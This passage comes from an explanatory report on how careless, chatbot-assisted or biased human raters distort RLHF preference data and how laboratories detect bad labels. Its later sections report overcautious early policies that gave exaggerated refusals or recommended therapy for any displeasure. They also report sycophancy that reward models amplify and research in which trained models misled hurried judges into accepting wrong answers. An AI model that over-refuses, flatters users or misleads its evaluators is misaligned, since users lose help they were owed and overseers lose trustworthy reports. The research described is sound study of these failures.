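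Fraud can be harder to spot than carelessness. Gazetteer SF quotes an unnamed former Mercor employee who alleged that a project manager had his father do most of a project that required doctoral-level computer science knowledge. The allegation is unproven. If something similar happened on a preference project, the laboratory would get mostly one person's preferences while believing it had paid for the judgement of many experts.

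### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater under pressure can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. Vendors forbid raters from using AI, but vendor employees told Dzieza that screening out AI-generated work is a constant struggle. No one appears to have published a figure for how often raters let a chatbot choose.

The best-known measurement of chatbot use by crowd workers is in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 people in about June 2023. To identify the summaries a chatbot had written, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 they generated with ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back from training.

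The classifier judged 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46%, more likely than not to come from a chatbot. It was at least 98% sure about 15 of them, or 33% of the total. The researchers then checked the results against a record of each worker's keystrokes. The classifier had labeled as human all five summaries that people typed without pasting anything. That is reassuring, but with only five summaries, even a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would get them all right about 8% of the time.

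Veselovsky and colleagues chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate may be lower where a person only has to click on an answer. But chatbots have become much better and more widely used since 2023. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of people on Prolific, another site for paid studies, admitted using a chatbot for open-ended questions. That is close to the earlier figure, which was based on detecting chatbot use, but the self-reported figure may be too low because people could lose their pay by admitting it.

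Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers who collect such data. Of the 100 who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed at least one case of chatbot use, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't show how many workers used a chatbot. The most common clues were a chatbot-like writing style and unusually fast work. Raters who only compare responses write nothing whose style could be checked, and those who consult a chatbot can avoid looking unusually fast by waiting before they click.

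Time targets may contaminate the data by encouraging contractors to use chatbots. One Mercor contractor's job was to write requests that a model would fail, and her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She told Dzieza that she switched off the tracking program, asked two chatbots for help, and then asked another to make the result sound more human. This is only one case, and it concerns writing prompts rather than choosing answers.

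Chatbot use does a different kind of damage from careless clicking. Suppose raters are evenly split between a plain answer and one with headings and bullet points. If some of them start choosing at random, the split stays even. But suppose they hand 30% of the comparisons to a chatbot that picks the formatted answer 80% of the time. The pooled preference for formatting becomes

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%

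If the policy starts equally likely to write either answer and trains to its optimum with β at 0.1, it will write the formatted one about 97% of the time. The laboratory would believe that people wanted the formatting. If the chatbot that raters consult is an earlier version of the model in training, or a competitor trained in a similar way, it may well choose answers that resemble its own. The new policy then moves towards that style, and the next chatbot that raters use may favour it even more.

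Raters who use a chatbot to write prompts can also narrow the data. Velutharambath and colleagues review research in which text written with a chatbot's help was less varied than text people wrote alone, and warn that training on it could make later models worse. A laboratory that deliberately uses AI judges knows which model gave each verdict and can test it for bias. If a rater secretly uses a chatbot to compare responses, the laboratory pays for human judgement it doesn't get and can't separate those comparisons from the rest.

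Attempts to stop workers from using chatbots have had limited success. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* disabled copying on the page, but a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone. Warnings are also common, but they may give workers the idea of using a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude in their review that such measures reduce chatbot use but don't end it.

Checking raters against trusted labels may not screen out those who use chatbots either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people recruited online each coded up to 20 texts using the instructions from published social-science studies. They consistently agreed with the studies' human coders less than language models did. If the same is true when raters compare responses, a vendor that keeps the raters who best match its trusted answers could be keeping the ones who ask a chatbot.

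## Catching bad labels while training continues

A lab rarely knows the right answer to a comparison, so it must detect careless or confused raters indirectly. It can check a rater's choices against agreed answers, the same rater's earlier choices, other raters' choices, or those of its own researchers. When training continues during collection, it must also do this quickly, because the reward model may learn from a bad choice long before anyone finds it.

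### Gold items

Vendors mix gold items, which have agreed answers, into a rater's ordinary work. If raters can't tell which items are gold, their scores on those items should show how well they label the rest.

In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters, using OpenAI's instructions and example comparisons. They judged many of the starting model's answers, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. Freelance raters then received these gold items alongside real ones. Scale kept a running estimate of each person's reliability, varied the share of gold items accordingly, and removed people who did badly.

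At first, raters could not tell the gold items from the ordinary ones, because the same model had written both. Training then changed the policy's answers, while the gold items stayed the same. In one task, raters picked the most cheerful continuation of a story. The starting model continued a scene at a police station with flat dialogue, whereas the trained policy had the constable smile with twinkling eyes. A rater who had read hundreds of cheerful continuations could guess that a flat one was a test and take care only over that. Ziegler and colleagues report that the items became distinguishable, but not whether any raters exploited this. Even an honest rater's score on the gold items would have become less informative, because it measured how well they judged the kind of answers the policy no longer wrote.

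The obvious remedy is to make new gold items from the current policy's answers, but this gets harder as the answers improve. Suppose three trusted raters judge each pair independently, and a pair becomes gold only if all three agree. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, 52% of pairs qualify, and fewer than 2% of those are labeled wrong. If the answers are closer in quality and each rater picks the better one only 60% of the time, 28% qualify, and 23% of those are labeled wrong.

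Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, instead use a reward model to find gold items. They select the pairs on which the model is most certain and suggest having people check them. On most of the six preference data sets they tried, the model matched the human choice for over 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

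They also tested such items on 90 people recruited online. Some saw ordinary-looking gold items, and others saw obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The ordinary-looking items were better at separating raters who answered the remaining questions accurately from those who didn't. However, the pairs a reward model is most certain about may be those where its bias is strongest. If it has learned to score longer responses higher, some of the gold items will test whether raters prefer longer responses too.

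A vendor also needs plenty of gold items, because workers notice repeats and can warn one another. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann et al., 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies. By that rule, a vendor needs about 32 gold items for a worker who makes 1,000 comparisons.

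Their own experiment used gold items openly, to give people feedback as they drew boxes around faces in photographs. Of five common remedies, including bonuses and splitting up the task, only feedback improved quality. The best version tested people at the start and regularly afterward, and attached consequences to their scores, which raised accuracy by 7.5%. A box around a face has a fairly clear right answer, though. When a comparison is close, the same feedback could teach raters to predict the vendor's taste.

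### How long a bad rater goes unnoticed

Suppose a laboratory requires 80% accuracy on gold items and one rater manages only 60%. The laboratory accepts a 5% chance of flagging someone who just meets the standard, and wants an 80% chance of catching the poor rater. The number of gold items it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% in a normal distribution. The laboratory would flag anyone who got 19 or fewer of the 29 right.

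If one item in ten is gold, the rater also submits about 260 live comparisons while working through those 29 gold items. A rater who is 70% accurate is harder to tell from one who meets the standard, so the test takes about 109 gold items.

| Share of items that are gold | Live comparisons before the test ends, 60% rater | Live comparisons before the test ends, 70% rater |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 550 | 2,070 |
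| 10% | 260 | 980 |
| 20% | 120 | 440 |
| 50% | 30 | 110 |

At two minutes an item, a test with one gold item in ten takes nearly ten hours of work. In the earlier example of a run with 60,000 comparisons, OpenAI would retrain the reward model about every 2,500 comparisons. With 20 equally busy raters, each would supply about 125 of those, so OpenAI would train two successive reward models on the poor rater's choices before the test ended. Ziegler and colleagues reported this kind of late detection but didn't say how many bad comparisons got through.

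A laboratory could hold back each rater's choices until that person had passed the next 29 gold items. With 20 raters, this would keep up to 5,200 comparisons from the reward model. Early in the same run, the policy writes about 20 answers for every new comparison, so it would write about 100,000 answers, or 5% of the run, while those comparisons were held back. Batched collection avoids this problem.

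Testing raters heavily at the start also shortens the delay for those who are poor from the beginning, but it doesn't catch those who pass and then lose interest. Regular retesting catches more of them but produces more false alarms. A rater who just meets the standard and takes a new test each week for ten weeks has a 40% chance of failing at least once, so a failed test is a better reason to retest someone than to remove them.

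Published label counts leave out the cost of this testing. Ziegler and colleagues did not count answers to quality-control questions or the work they discarded from poor raters. They note that in a short run these uncounted labels can easily outnumber the ones used, although several projects can share the cost of finding good raters.

Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' theory, a rater who earns a bonus for passing reduces their effort until they are just above the pass mark, so extra gold items help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Related calculations in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) favour paying in proportion to the score. The company can then halve its loss from not seeing a rater's effort by doubling the number of checks, whereas with a pass-or-fail bonus it needs nearly four times as many to do the same.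 However, the image workers whom Hata and colleagues studied stayed well above the pass mark, with an average accuracy of over 90% when the mark was 70%.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

A vendor can instead repeat some comparisons and check whether the rater makes the same choice. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the repeats can come from the current policy, so they don't become recognisable the way OpenAI's gold items did. Repeats test one rater's consistency within a round, while anchor items test for drift between rounds.

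Liu, Wang and colleagues work out how informative such repeats are. In their model, a rater takes care over a share η of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. If careful judgements repeat themselves with probability s, the rater's two choices match with probability

½ + η × (s − ½)

If s is 90%, someone who is always careful matches their earlier choice 90% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of pairs matches it 82% of the time. By the same test as before, a laboratory needs about 105 repeats to tell the two apart.

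Liu, Wang and colleagues expect careful people to be highly consistent, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports only 68% self-agreement. If careful raters are no more consistent than that, the two rates are 68% and 64%, and the test needs roughly 1,060 repeats. Repeated items would then be useful mainly for finding people who are careless most of the time.

A lazy rater can also be perfectly consistent, for example by always clicking the answer on the left. Showing the pair again with the answers swapped exposes that habit, but not the habit of always picking the longer answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest scoring each rater on several kinds of consistency, including over time and under changes of wording and order, and giving inconsistent raters less weight in reward-model training. They leave open how to combine the scores. A rater who scores 0.9 over time, 0.9 on wording and 0.3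 on order gets 0.7 if the laboratory takes the average and 0.3 if it takes the lowest. Taking the lowest seems safer here, because a rater whose choice depends on the order of the answers isn't comparing them.

### Review by researchers

Researchers can judge a sample of the pairs a rater has judged and measure how often the rater agrees with them. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI used such a test to select raters for InstructGPT and set a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement.

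Comparing a rater's labels with a researcher's works poorly when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose careful people, including the researcher, each prefer answer A 70% of the time. A careful rater then agrees with the researcher on 58% of pairs, because both pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both pick B with probability 0.3 × 0.3. A rater who is careful on only 80% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest agrees on 56.4%. Telling these two raters apart takes about 5,900 reviewed pairs.

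Real data also contain clearer pairs, which help. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many reviewed labels per rater a laboratory would need on four preference data sets, assuming an ideal test for which the split in opinion among people in general is already known for each pair. On three of the data sets, the laboratory would need between 100 and 500. They point out that a company that can afford to have experts check a few hundred of each rater's 1,000 weekly labels could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

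Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead spot-checked raters' writing and did not filter raters by which replies they chose. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies. They looked mainly at the 20 or so people who supplied most of the data, kept a list of those they liked, and banned a few whose work was very poor. Writing takes only a few minutes to assess and doesn't require an agreed answer. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

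Bai and colleagues never tested the guess directly. They later compared researchers' choices with raters' choices on about 320 examples, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects, but they suspected that the examples were unusually hard.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This suggests that some of the disagreement was random error, which a reward model partly averages out. But some errors were systematic. Raters often preferred replies with broken links because few of them checked, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score such replies higher. Testing how well raters write doesn't reveal whether they check links.

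### Agreement between raters

A laboratory can have several raters judge the same pair and look for those who often disagree with the rest. In 2019, OpenAI sent 5% of its queries to five raters each, and those queries accounted for about a fifth of all the labels.

After the project, two of the OpenAI researchers judged 100 of these queries themselves. Everyone chose the best of four answers, so two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time.

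| Who agreed | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margin of error is 2 percentage points for two raters and 5 for the other rows. The paper's main text describes the 38% and 46% differently, as agreement between researchers and raters. The appendix table is probably the better guide because it gives separate figures for each pairing.

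Even the researchers, who designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, disagreed nearly four times in ten. Ziegler and colleagues say this ambiguity made it hard to spot poor raters quickly. They suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with an answer instead of choosing the best one, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

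Raters matched the researchers more often than they matched one another on cheerful continuations, but less often on summaries. Random error would produce the first pattern, since a careless choice matches a careful one more often than it matches another careless one. The second would appear if raters shared a standard that the researchers didn't. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of either pattern. All 100 queries also used the starting model's answers, so the table can't show whether agreement changed as the policy improved.

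### When agreement checks remove the wrong people

Raters who share a bias agree with each other more often, so removing raters with low agreement can make the data worse. Suppose eight of ten raters always pick the longer answer, while the other two read carefully and pick the better one. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. The eight agree with their colleagues 91% of the time on average, and the two careful raters only 64%. A vendor that requires 75% agreement removes both careful raters. The remaining eight agree perfectly, but the share of wrong labels rises from 32% to 40%.

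The same rule also removes honest raters who hold minority views. If 80% of raters prefer cautious medical advice and 20% prefer frank advice, removing everyone who usually disagrees with the majority leaves only those who prefer caution. The reward model then learns from labels that make the preference for caution look unanimous.

Coyne argues that the right check depends on the raters' role. If they apply the researchers' own judgement to more cases than the researchers have time for, it makes sense to test them on gold items written by the researchers and remove raters who depart from those. If raters report on facts, such as whether an answer contains an error, agreement between them is some evidence that they are right. If they represent the public, a laboratory should expect them to disagree, and neither gold items nor agreement is a suitable check.

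According to Coyne, OpenAI openly used its InstructGPT raters in the first way, while Anthropic relied more on raters' independent judgement. Instructions often leave the raters' role unclear. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Two careful raters could read that differently, and a vendor that scored them on agreement would blame one of them for a disagreement caused by the wording.

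Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and choosing a method for each. A laboratory might use gold items for factual errors and a representative group, with no agreement test, for how cautious the model should be. Repeated items could help with judgments about caution, since a rater who disagrees with others but answers consistently may hold a minority view, while one who is also inconsistent is probably careless. This check doesn't identify the eight hurried raters in the example above, who agree with everyone but the two careful people.

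### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When several people judge the same items, a statistical method can estimate each person's reliability without gold items. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method estimates the true answers using the raters' estimated reliability, then re-estimates their reliability from those answers, and repeats.

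Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 44, Cal alone disagrees on 30, Ben alone on 14, and Ana alone on 12.

1. Treat the majority choice as correct. Ana is then right on 88 pairs, Ben on 86 and Cal on 70.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each majority is to be right. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Cal, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30) × (0.12/0.88), or about 1.95 to 1. That is a 66% chance.
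3. Recalculate each person's accuracy, counting every pair by these chances. On the 12 pairs where Ana stood alone, she now gets 34% credit for each instead of none. The new accuracies are 86% for Ana, 84% for Ben and 63% for Cal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 90%, 80% and 60%.

| Who disagreed | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
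|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Cal | 30 | 95% | 96% |
| Ben | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Ana | 12 | 66% | 40% |

At the end, Ana's choice is more likely to be right than Ben's and Cal's together. A simple vote would have gone against her on all 12 pairs. The full method also allows for different kinds of mistake, so it can identify someone who is usually right but calls too many pairs a tie.

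The calculation assumes that each pair has one true answer and that people make mistakes independently. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) point out in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* that most standard quality-control methods share these assumptions, and that open-ended tasks often break them. With the ten raters above, the calculation would start from the majority answer and rate the eight hurried raters as nearly perfect and the careful two as poor.

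Researchers can guard against unreliable raters by judging some items themselves. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) presents a method that uses such judgements and can find a set of high-quality items even when most raters are unreliable. The result is theoretical and concerns picking good items rather than comparing pairs, but it shows that a laboratory doesn't have to trust the majority if it has some trusted judgements of its own.

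### Training with reliability estimates

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, build the Dawid–Skene method into preference training. They estimate each rater's reliability and the most likely true choice for each pair, discard tied pairs, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters vote, a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as one with a three-to-two split.

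They tested this on several datasets, including MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained with DPO beat a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, an automatic test with difficult requests.

| How the training data treated the votes | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Simple vote, equal weights | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, extra weight where raters agreed | 42.5% |
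| Simple vote, least confident choices removed | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates, equal weights | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and extra weight | 46.6% |

On this test, the reliability estimates alone did barely better than dropping the choices raters said they were unsure about, though they led by more on AlpacaEval. The estimates also removed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Part of the gain may therefore have come from training on clearer pairs, and a live loop produces fewer of those as the policy improves.

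Results with other models and training methods were mostly positive but uneven. The largest gain came on a second data set, HelpSteer2. Ordinary training on it with SimPO, a variant of DPO, cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding the reliability method raised it to 26.1%, still below where the model had started. With a Qwen model trained by DPO on MultiPref, the method lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by about a point. Automatic judges scored all of these tests, so the scores don't show whether people would prefer the resulting models' answers.

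The method also requires a record of who made each choice, and enough choices from each person. Some MultiPref raters scored so low that they looked as if they were doing more harm than good, but Huang and colleagues found that most had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first in the record as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Training still improved in most cases, but a vendor couldn't tell from these scores which raters to retrain.

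In a live loop, a laboratory could update these estimates after each batch and retrain the reward model with the corrected weights. But most comparisons in projects like InstructGPT had only one rater, so the laboratory would have to estimate each rater's reliability from the few pairs that several people judged.

### Good labels and a reversed reward

All of these checks test for faults in the raters' choices, but the training code can also be at fault. Ziegler and colleagues report that they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising OpenAI's code, so training pushed the policy towards answers that raters would have scored lowest.

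A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the bug that reversed the reward also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English. OpenAI had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

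No test of the raters could have caught this, since accurate labels made the outcome worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater who sees something badly wrong halt the training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line. This would work only while raters were reading the current policy's answers, as they do in online collection. OpenAI's software could also have tracked how often raters preferred the current policy to the starting one, which the team already measured in its online runs, and paused training when that rate fell sharply.

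An alarm that stops training is useful only if raters are willing to raise it. Raters paid by the task lose work when a run stops, and those who fear losing access to the platform have a reason to keep quiet. A laboratory that wanted raters to raise the alarm would have to pay them during the stoppage, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

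## How collection errors change what the model learns

Some wrong labels get through whatever checks a laboratory uses. If the errors go in both directions, they mostly weaken what the reward model learns. If they tend to favor one kind of response, they can teach the reward model to prefer the opposite of what careful raters would choose, and policy training then exaggerates the mistake.

### Random error and shared bias

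Suppose raters record the wrong choice with probability e, for reasons unrelated to the answers. If they would prefer answer A with probability p when they made no mistakes, the recorded preference is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

When raters are wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), an 80% preference for A becomes 68%. A is still preferred as long as raters are wrong less than half the time.

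A habit that many raters share can reverse the preference the model learns. Suppose careful raters would prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but a quarter of all labels go to the longer answer regardless, perhaps because hurried raters take length as a sign of effort. The shorter answer then gets only 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, of the labels. As in earlier examples, the table assumes that the policy starts equally likely to write either answer and trains to its optimum with β at 0.1.

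| Labels | Recorded preference for the shorter answer | Score gap | Shorter answers from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 25% given to the longer answer regardless | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

The habit does far more damage even though it produces fewer wrong labels, 15% against 20%. (The longer answer would have won some of those pairs anyway.)

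Close pairs are the easiest to reverse. The habit would have to determine 37.5% of labels to reverse an 80% preference, but only about 4% to reverse a 52% preference. Later rounds contain more close pairs, so a habit too weak to matter in the first round could determine many results in the last.

Random error can also do harm. If e is 0.2, no recorded preference can exceed 80%, so the reward model's scores for two answers can differ by at most 1.39. Even if one answer contains a dangerous mistake that every careful rater would reject, the reward model learns that a fifth of raters preferred it.

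Random error can change which answer a reward model scores higher if raters make more mistakes about one quality than another. Suppose careful raters pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, and a friendly answer over a blunt one 65% of the time. If the reward model learns the two qualities separately and adds them up, a blunt, accurate answer scores 0.77 points higher than a friendly, inaccurate one. Now suppose hurried raters, with no bias towards friendliness, make mistakes on 30% of the accuracy pairs, which take time to check, and on 5% of the friendliness pairs. The recorded preferences become 62% for accuracy and 63.5% for friendliness, and the friendly, inaccurate answer scores 0.06 points higher.

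It is hard to tell from finished data how much of a pattern comes from bias. In the reward-model training data that *RRM* (2024) analyses, about 60% of the preferred answers were the longer ones, but longer answers are often better. Removing the pattern can also cause failures. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which balancing answer lengths weakened the link between length and reward, but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

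A small number of labels can have a large effect if few others involve the same feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that preferred answers containing lists 51% of the time. Its training data had been filtered to remove such formatting. After researchers added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the model preferred lists 77.5% of the time. A laboratory that knows only its overall error rate could easily miss such a problem.

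### Correlated errors and lost precision

Raters who share a vendor, a set of instructions or a bad week may make similar mistakes. If the errors in any two labels have correlation c, then n labels give as precise an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at only 0.02, 1,000 labels are worth about 48. Collecting 10,000 from the same group raises this to just under 50, and no amount of further collection will get past 50, which is 1/c.

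If the true preference is 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels and 7 points with 48. One group of raters might therefore record 53% and another 67%, even if such groups are right on average. To improve the estimate, a laboratory needs to add separate groups rather than collect more labels from the same one.

Correlated errors affect how precisely the average preference is estimated, but a shared habit shifts the average. If a quarter of labels always go to the longer answer, the average preference for the shorter one is 45%, whether or not the remaining errors are correlated. Adding groups with the same habit would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

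Within a single project, a laboratory trains on one set of labels, so a group of labelers that happens to be 7 points off can have the same effect on the reward model as a permanent 7-point bias. The laboratory can tell the two apart only by collecting labels from other groups under other conditions.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions could cause both problems. Raters who see the same distressing material under the same pressures may develop similar states of mind, which could affect the reward. If a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain shifts their choices by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ.

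In one illustration, strain affects 20% of labels and shifts each of those choices by 15 percentage points. This moves the average by 3 points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. In another calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters in preference work.

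Agreement checks could miss such a shift, because they can miss any bias that raters share. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons could also miss it if the same strained raters had made those comparisons, since the model would still predict them well.

Only one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions directly concerns raters. They expect raters' preference for unconditional sympathy to grow with total exposure to distressing material. Researchers with access to a laboratory's private records would still have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the work.

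The other four predictions are about finished models. A model trained on strained raters' choices should show the pattern mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions. Models trained with different raters should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should offer more sympathy relative to practical advice, and should more often engage with someone who mentions suicidal thoughts instead of giving a stock refusal.

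A model could meet these four predictions even if none of its raters were strained. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may deliberately make its model warm, that a voice feature can make it seem warmer, and that users may see emotions that aren't there. Their planned pilot compares three versions of Tulu 3 on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it can't show where a style came from.

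Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment that randomly assigns raters to distressing or neutral material and then has everyone judge the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such studies would need ethical review because they could harm participants.

### How policy training magnifies a small tilt

With β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3 at the optimum, so a policy that gave that answer half the time would then give it 77% of the time. At Anthropic's setting of 0.001, the size of the change would depend mainly on when training stopped.

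How much training magnifies a behaviour also depends on the starting policy, and the increase is largest when the policy already varies. The same tilt raises an answer's probability from 30% to 59%, but from 1% to only about 3%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They prove that light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can matter more than the average.

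Rejection sampling can amplify a bias just as strongly, because it uses only the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, and 10% of a policy's answers agreed, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 answers would produce an agreeing one about 81% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect would normally be smaller.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Training can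 therefore strengthen either flattery or honesty, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

The tilt toward agreement may come from how a laboratory collects comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because they may believe the mistake in their own question. Anthropic and Meta both collected comparisons this way. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues have published a test of the conjecture, but a laboratory could test it by having other raters judge a sample of the same pairs. If those raters also preferred agreement, for example because it seemed kinder, having different people write the prompts and judge the answers wouldn't solve the problem.

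Reward models can also exaggerate preferences that raters hold only weakly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses built to isolate one feature at a time, and concludes that standard training magnifies small skews in the data. Live collection can help correct such errors. If the reward model overvalues length, the policy will write very long answers, which raters can reject in the next round. But if the raters favour length by habit, new comparisons will only confirm the error.

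### Summarisers that copied

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained online copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news stories. Raters still preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news stories.

The model may have copied because that was the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and any careful judge might prefer a true copied sentence to a false paraphrase. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. Another model, trained on human-written summaries before the same number of comparisons, copied only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

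The difference between these models also shows that raters' choices only partly caused the copying. The policy's starting point affected how much it copied, because reinforcement learning builds on behaviour the policy already shows.

Ziegler and colleagues used the first three sentences of each text, copied verbatim, as a baseline, and raters preferred these to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Accuracy doesn't easily explain this preference. Since the baseline involved no training, the preference must come from the raters, their instructions or the quality of the human summaries. It fits the suspicion that raters were checking mainly for copying.

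The raters may have been following instructions, though. OpenAI told them to mark down summaries that added information not in the text. A Reddit user summarising their own post can easily add a detail or a joke, and a rater would be right to penalise the summary under that rule. Ziegler and colleagues didn't report how accurate the human summaries were, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from haste.

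Online collection could have corrected the copying if raters had objected to it. They had fewer chances to do so as training went on, because most new comparisons involved several answers from a policy that nearly always copied. This and the weaker quality control probably allowed the copying to persist, but the experiment can't show that slower, better-checked raters would have prevented it.

### An instruction that made models overcautious

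Bai and colleagues asked red-teaming raters to pick the more harmful of two replies. They believe this contributed to their early policies giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, a policy might recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Raters were told to pick the worse of two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. So after the first exchange, they were usually comparing replies in a conversation that had already taken a harmful turn. This helps explain why the data seldom contained thoughtful refusals, such as ones that try to talk the user out of a harmful plan. The labels still showed which reply was better, because it was the one the rater didn't pick.

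This could happen even if every rater was alert and followed the instruction. It is the most direct case here of a collection procedure limiting what a model could learn, but Bai and colleagues give another cause that would apply under any instruction. A policy can score well on harmful requests by learning to say it can't answer, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. Their policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores could still rise.

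Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training. This didn't require a new instruction for raters, so the balance of prompts was probably an important cause. Raters' standards may also have mattered. If careful people consider a refusal the least harmful response, asking them to pick the less harmful reply would also reward refusals.

Bai and colleagues didn't report a comparison with models trained on choices of the better reply, so it is unclear how much of the overcaution came from the original wording.

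### Wrong answers that hurried judges accepted

If judges have too little time to check an answer, a model might learn to sound right when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after its training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

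Training the model made people approve more of its answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
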